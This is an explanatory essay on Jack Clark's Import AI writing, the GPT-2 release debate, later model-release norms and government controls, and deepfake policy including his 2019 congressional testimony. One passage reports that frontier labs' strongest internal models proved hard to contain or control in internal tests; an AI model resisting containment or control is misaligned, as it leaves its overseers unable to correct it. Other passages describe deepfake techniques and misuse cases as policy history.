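Clark asked less of other researchers than OpenAI had asked of itself. In issue 140, he wrote about CityFlow, a collection of video from 40 traffic cameras for training programs to follow vehicles across a city. He expected police and intelligence agencies to use the technology and wished the paper had discussed this. In issue 148, he wrote that a new drone racing dataset could help armies and terrorists as well as businesses, but he welcomed it as a way to measure progress. He didn't suggest withholding either dataset. He consistently wanted researchers to write about possible harms, and the field largely came to agree that they should.

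### What lasted

In 2020 NeurIPS began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, including harmful ones. It later moved this requirement into a checklist, which now includes a question about safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse and lists language models as an example. In 2021 the Partnership on AI published recommendations that repeated one conclusion from the dinner, that laboratories should review the consequences of a project early. In 2023 it advised developers of the most advanced models to start with staged releases and restricted access.

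RAIL licences also became popular. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion were both released under versions of them in 2022. Clark's objection remained valid, since people used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real women regardless of the licence.

Hugging Face moved far from its 2019 position. It became the main website for sharing AI models, and in a submission to the US government, Hugging Face (2024) described itself as an open platform "working to make AI accessible and broadly available". *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper listed by Hugging Face, analysed 851,000 models from the site. It found that American companies were losing their dominance to Chinese firms and smaller developers, and that developers were disclosing less about their models. Anandkumar's complaint about reproducibility still applies to many of the models that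 anyone can now download.

OpenAI mostly stopped releasing its language models' files. It kept GPT-3, the successor it announced in 2020, on its own computers and sold access. This changed the argument, because a company can monitor a service and change its terms. AI Dungeon, an adventure game that Clark had recommended in issue 144, began on GPT-2 and later moved to GPT-3. In 2021 OpenAI found that some players were using it to write sexual stories about children, and made the game's developer filter out such content. OpenAI could not have enforced a filter on people running GPT-2 at home. Selling access was also good business, so it's hard to say how much of the change was due to safety.

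In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. First, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, and judged the result not dangerous enough to stop the release. OpenAI used the Middlebury researchers' method but made an important improvement by running the test before anyone else had the model.

Other companies still withhold some systems. Clark reported in *Import AI 377* that Microsoft was not yet releasing VALL-E 2, which can clone a voice from three seconds of audio.

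### Clark's second thoughts

By 2024 Clark was at Anthropic, a company he had co-founded that competed with OpenAI. In June he published an essay on the GPT-2 decision, and the programmer Simon Willison excerpted it in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024). Clark still thought well-informed forecasts of AI risks would come true at some point. But he admitted "we have a poor record" of working out when, on what scale and how severely, and he called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present-day policy.

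GPT-2 fits that description well. In 2019 Clark estimated that the technology would need a year or two to mature before people could use it for disinformation. Four days before Willison's post, OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns that were using its models, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. Clark's forecast was right about the kind of misuse, but it was several years early and too pessimistic about the effects up to then.

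By then, cost was no longer an obstacle to copying GPT-2. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch now cost about $20. That figure was for the smallest version, but in July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, trained a full-sized one in a day for $672.

Clark also warned that governments rarely give up power once they have it. "Policy is a ratchet", he wrote, so people should be extremely cautious about what they hand over. He stood by one recommendation from 2019, that governments should monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society, which is a much smaller power than deciding what a company may release.

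### Release decisions in 2026

The US government acquired something close to that larger power two years later. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare analysed the new arrangement in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

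In 2019 OpenAI itself made the decision to release GPT-2 and could not have reversed it. Anthropic's models were withdrawn and restored within three weeks, which was possible because customers used them as a service and never had the files. The old argument that release is irreversible still applies fully to models whose files are public. It is much weaker for hosted models, though any harm people do with one before its withdrawal is permanent.

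The danger laboratories worry about has also changed. Axios reported in November 2026 that many staff no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Those models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, others wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

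GPT-2 could do harm only if a person misused it, so withholding it dealt with the risk as long as nobody copied it. A model that its own developers struggle to contain is a risk even if they never release it, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Outsiders are also less able to judge the warning than they were in 2019, when anyone who doubted OpenAI could try the small model and two students could build the large one with $50,000 of computing. The public has no comparable way to check what Anthropic and OpenAI employees say about models that only their companies have.

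## Deepfake policy and Clark's testimony to Congress

The GPT-2 debate was about whether a lab should release a tool for making fakes. But anyone could already download tools for making fake videos, so politicians wanted to know what to do about the fakes themselves. On 13 June 2019 the House Intelligence Committee put that question to Clark and three other witnesses. Clark had been writing about the question in Import AI since at least February.

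### Faces, voices and words

In issue 132, on 4 February, Clark covered FaceForensics++, a collection of fake videos for training forgery detectors. Researchers in Germany and Italy had taken 1,000 YouTube videos, largely of newsreaders, interviews and bloggers, and altered each one by three methods. One method, DeepFakes, trains one neural network to reduce pictures of two people's faces to short descriptions, and a separate network for each person to turn the descriptions back into pictures of that person. To make a fake, the forger feeds a picture of the first person into the shared network and sends the resulting description to the second person's network, which produces the second person's face with the first person's expression.

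Clark reported that 143 people could tell real videos from fake ones 71% of the time at high quality and 61% at low quality. The percentages are right, but participants in the study, *FaceForensics++* (2019), judged still images, not videos. Most were computer science students, and each judged 60 images that disappeared after two, four or six seconds. Half the images were fake, so guessing would have scored 50%. The result is weak evidence of how well ordinary viewers would judge a video, where clumsy lip movements might reveal a fake. The best detection program was 97% accurate at high quality and 87% at low quality in identifying which of the three forgery methods, if any, had produced an image. But it had been trained on fakes made with those same three methods, and a forger could use a different one.

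Clark thought it an open question whether forgers or detectors would come out ahead. Two weeks later, in issue 134, he was more doubtful and questioned whether the race between generators and detectors could ever stabilize. He was writing about a contest in detecting fake speech, for which Google had supplied thousands of phrases in 68 synthetic voices.

In issue 133, Clark discussed the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, a bill proposed by Ben Sasse, a Republican senator from Nebraska. It defined a deepfake as an audio or visual recording made or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable observer" to show what a person really said or did. The bill would have banned making deepfakes for distribution in order to help with a crime or a tort (a wrong, such as defamation, that the victim can sue over). The maximum sentence would have been two years in prison, or ten if the deepfake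 was likely to affect politics or lead to violence. Clark liked the definition, thought it sensible to "punish bad people for doing bad things", and was pleased that Sasse had left basic research alone.

Leaving research alone suited OpenAI, which announced GPT-2 three days later, but there is a good argument for it, since the same techniques have many harmless uses. The bill's main weakness was that it applied only to deepfakes that helped somebody do something already unlawful. It therefore mostly added a penalty, and prosecutors would still have had to find the forger. Clark described the bill in February as a recent proposal and did not mention that it had already lapsed. Sasse had introduced it on 21 December 2018, and unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, which happened on 3 January.

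In issue 150, three days before the hearing, Clark covered a system that changes what people say on video. When the user edits a transcript, the program breaks the new words into sounds, searches about an hour of footage of the speaker for matching mouth shapes, joins them on a 3D model of the face, and uses a neural network to turn the result into realistic video. *Text-based Editing of Talking-head Video* (2019) reports that 138 people tested the system and gave 2,993 responses; Clark mistakenly wrote that about 2,900 people had tested it. Participants rated the edited clips as real 59.6% of the time, and two sets of genuine clips 80.6% and 82.2%.

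Clark's percentages were about right, so his mistake mainly made the study look much bigger than it was. The participants knew they were in a study of video editing, which probably explains why they doubted nearly a fifth of the genuine clips. They still trusted the edited clips a good deal less, which means many of them had noticed something wrong. Clark concluded more broadly that confidence in a video would come to depend on "systems surrounding the media, rather than the media itself", and much of his advice to Congress followed from that.

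### The hearing

In May somebody slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her seem drunk. The edit involved no AI. Millions of people watched the video on Facebook within 48 hours. YouTube deleted it, while Facebook labelled it false and limited its spread. Two British artists then tested Facebook by posting a deepfake of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, boasting that he could control the future, and Facebook left that up too. The day before the hearing, Warne (2019) reported in Fortune that Facebook was not due to send anyone. The article called OpenAI, Clark's employer, "an AI think tank", though OpenAI had set up a company to take investors' money three months earlier.

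The transcript is the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Adam Schiff, the Democratic chairman, opened the hearing by playing several fakes, including a cloned voice that a journalist had used to fool his mother. Schiff was mainly worried about the 2020 election.

David Doermann had run a programme on detecting altered media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He told the committee that software could identify particular kinds of deepfake in 15 or 20 minutes, but not at the scale of a social network. (YouTube's users were then uploading about 500 hours of video a minute.) He said the software worked only because forgers had concentrated on fooling the eye and had not yet tried to hide other traces of their changes. He wanted ordinary people and journalists to have the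 detection tools, and he wanted platforms to delay posts while they checked them, as live television does for a few seconds.

Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland, talked about individual victims, including the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. After Ayyub wrote an article in 2018, people circulated a fake sex video of her, along with her home address and threats of rape. She stayed off the internet for months and couldn't work. Denny Heck, a Democrat from Washington state, asked whether this would have been a crime in America. Citron thought the video's maker would probably have escaped prosecution, because federal cyberstalking law requires repeated conduct by the same person.

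Clint Watts, who studied influence operations at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, expected Russia and China to use deepfakes to discredit officials and set off violence. He wanted the government to prepare rapid rebuttals. He also warned that the greatest threat might come from companies, political groups and public relations firms inside the United States.

Clark's opening statement was the least alarming of the four. He called AI "an accelerant" to an old problem and argued that the government could have been measuring AI's progress for years, because researchers publish most of their methods.

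### Clark's written testimony

Clark was more pessimistic in the *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019). He began by telling the committee that fakes would get worse and that few technical remedies would work on their own. He said people would have to distrust digital media by default, unless a reliable source vouched for it or it carried some mark of authenticity.

Clark was less exact than Sasse about what counts as a deepfake. He treated deepfakes as one kind of fake media among several, alongside cloned voices and machine-written text such as GPT-2's. In his account, a program makes all of these by taking the patterns in one set of data and applying them to another, for example to make one person's voice sound like someone else's. He mainly attributed falling costs to scientists and engineers, who keep improving these methods for many good reasons, including speech translation and medical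 research, and usually publish them. The equipment was also cheap, since a desktop computer with a good graphics card was enough. While preparing his testimony, Clark searched the web for deepfake tools and found several that ran in a browser and many more on the code-sharing site GitHub. He did not look closely at the paid services because so many others were free.

He therefore saw little point in trying to control the software. His best example of an alternative concerned telephone fraud. Criminals who use cloned voices usually also need to disguise the number they are calling from, so phone companies can make the fraud harder without any controls on AI.

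Clark's technical recommendations were about detection. A program that generates fakes often learns by trying to fool a detector, so a better detector can lead to better fakes. Clark wanted long-term public funding for detection, including research into whether detectors could ever keep an advantage. In the meantime, he advised platforms to combine detectors with other evidence, such as whether the account posting a video behaved like a bot, so that a forger would have to fool several systems at once.

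Clark suggested that social media companies confirm when a clip came unaltered from a phone's camera, and prominently label anything whose origin they could not establish. Editing software could log changes so that viewers could trace a video's history. He also wanted platforms and news organisations to train large generators and detectors and share them privately with one another, an arrangement similar to OpenAI's partnership scheme for GPT-2.

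Clark expected the government to need "large-scale regulation" eventually but did not ask for any yet. He recommended that it develop standard tests of how good fakes and detectors were, hire people who could run them, teach the public about AI, and pay for more research and competitions. He also proposed funding studies of how fields such as gene editing and nuclear science deal with dangerous research. (One sentence about what governments should do breaks off in the middle, so he may have had another idea.)

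This was sensible advice, but governments, platforms and news organisations would have done nearly all the work. AI laboratories only had to think about their publication norms. Clark had asked the AI community for ideas on Twitter, and one common theme in the 25 replies was, unsurprisingly, that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive.

Clark's more serious omission was sexual deepfakes. In September 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. The committee had asked about national security, which partly explains the omission, but Clark's proposals would have done little for Ayyub, because a sexual deepfake can humiliate the person in it even when viewers don't believe it is real.

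### Platform liability and free speech

The sharpest disagreement was over Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Citron wanted Congress to limit this protection to companies that moderate content reasonably. Devin Nunes, the committee's senior Republican, objected that the filters would reflect the political bias of whoever built them. Citron replied that courts decide what counts as reasonable in every negligence case.

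She also thought that Facebook should have removed the Pelosi video. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, called this one of the scarier things he had heard that morning, because a rule against altered videos could also catch satire. Watts agreed, citing the satirical newspaper The Onion's doctored pictures of Joe Biden waxing his car at the White House, and preferred labels to removal. Citron didn't want to ban satire either, and she defended Facebook's decision to leave the fake Zuckerberg video up. The problem, in her view, was that a moderator has to decide which videos are jokes, often within hours, and the people sharing a video may not agree.

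Clark mostly stayed out of the debate over platform liability. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked whether the law should treat platforms as publishers. Clark answered that people would set up new sites to get round the rules, and that he would rather verify content and hold the users who posted it responsible. When Welch asked who would be liable for a fake video that ruined a company's stock market launch, Clark said he would "defer to the lawyer".

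He suggested that academics could help reduce political bias by developing open technical standards for judging whether something was fake. Such standards could establish that a clip was altered, but they wouldn't have settled the Pelosi case, because everyone at the hearing accepted that the video was altered. They disagreed about what Facebook should have done next.

Clark spoke with more confidence about journalism, his old profession. He told André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, that deepfakes would make it trivial to discredit a reporter and few news organisations could afford the extra fact-checking. When Schiff asked how many viewers of the Pelosi video would learn it was doctored, Clark guessed a tiny minority, though he had no figures.

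Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked the panel whether the algorithms that create deepfakes should be open-source. Doermann said yes, because people needed the tools to judge media for themselves and adversaries would learn the methods anyway. Clark did not answer, although this was the question closest to his own job and he worked for the only organisation in the room that was withholding a model.

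Clark told Import AI's readers almost nothing about this. In issue 151, he gave the hearing two short paragraphs and some links. He wrote that he had tried to convey the "immense utility" of AI while calling for measures to make society more resilient, and that his Twitter form had worked well. He did not list his recommendations or mention the dispute over platforms. The next two issues mentioned neither the hearing nor his second appearance before Congress that month, for which he submitted another *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) to the House science committee on 26 June.

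### What happened to the recommendations

Congress took up the research proposals, which many people besides Clark had been making, fairly quickly. In December 2019 it ordered a report on foreign use of deepfakes and authorised a prize of up to $5 million for detection tools. A year later it told the National Science Foundation to support research on fake media, and told NIST, the federal standards agency, to support work on measuring it.

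Later research mostly supported Clark's doubts about detectors. Facebook announced the results of a large detection contest in June 2020. The best score on the public test videos was about 83%, but no program got more than about 65% right on videos the entrants had never seen. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) compared 95 detectors with 200 people. On phone videos of everyday activities, the detectors were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the people were right 78% of the time. In the older study that Clark had reported in issue 132, a program did better than people, but the people saw only still images and the program had been trained on the forgers' methods. Postiglione and colleagues also found that people tended to miss the best fakes, while detectors flagged genuine videos. Since people and detectors make different mistakes, Clark's advice to combine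 detectors with other evidence still looks right.

Later events supported his point about telephone numbers. In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The calls appeared to come from a former head of the state's Democratic Party. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind them $6 million for faking the number, and the phone company paid $1 million for vouching for it. A jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges, so the rules on caller identification were more useful here than the criminal law.

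The technology industry also built something close to the verification system he described. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded a group called C2PA in 2021 to write a common standard. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of where a file came from and how it has changed, and software can detect tampering with the record. But a forger can delete the record, and platforms often do too. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, and only in the description. A month earlier Nikon had revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it had not taken.

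If people follow Clark's advice to distrust unverified media, they may also distrust genuine media with missing records. A real video of police violence from an old phone has no signature, so the police can call it fake. Citron called this benefit to liars the "liar's dividend". Clark knew about the danger, and had cited Gabon, where suspicion of a genuine-looking government video preceded an attempted coup. He described another drawback in a short story published that July, in which cameras sign everything they record. People become afraid to record anything embarrassing, and teenagers and terrorists switch to AI-generated video.

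Congress did not revive Sasse's approach. In June 2019, beSpacific reported, Representative Yvette Clarke introduced a bill that would have required deepfake creators to add an irremovable watermark, but that bill did not pass either. The main federal law on deepfakes, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, addresses the harm that Citron described and Clark left out. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if a child. Since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

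The act gives platforms a specific duty without rewriting Section 230. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the campaign group where Citron was vice president in 2019, welcomed the criminal penalties but opposed the removal rule because it feared people would use false requests to get lawful material taken down. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and are penalized only for leaving material up, so they will probably remove too much.

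Election deepfakes have been harder to regulate, largely for the reason Himes gave. More than twenty states have passed laws on them. In 2024 California passed one law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election videos and another banning their distribution. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down the platform law because it conflicted with Section 230 and the distribution ban because it violated the First Amendment.

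Labelling has its problems too. In 2019 Heck asked who should be responsible for it. Citron suggested the creator, as with political advertisements, but agreed with him that American law could not reach a creator abroad. A labelling rule would have done little in New Hampshire either, because the man responsible disguised his telephone number and was unlikely to label his fake. He was an American political consultant, so Watts had been right to look for the threat at home. Watts had also asked Congress to ban elected officials from making fakes, and Citron had wanted candidates to promise not to use them.
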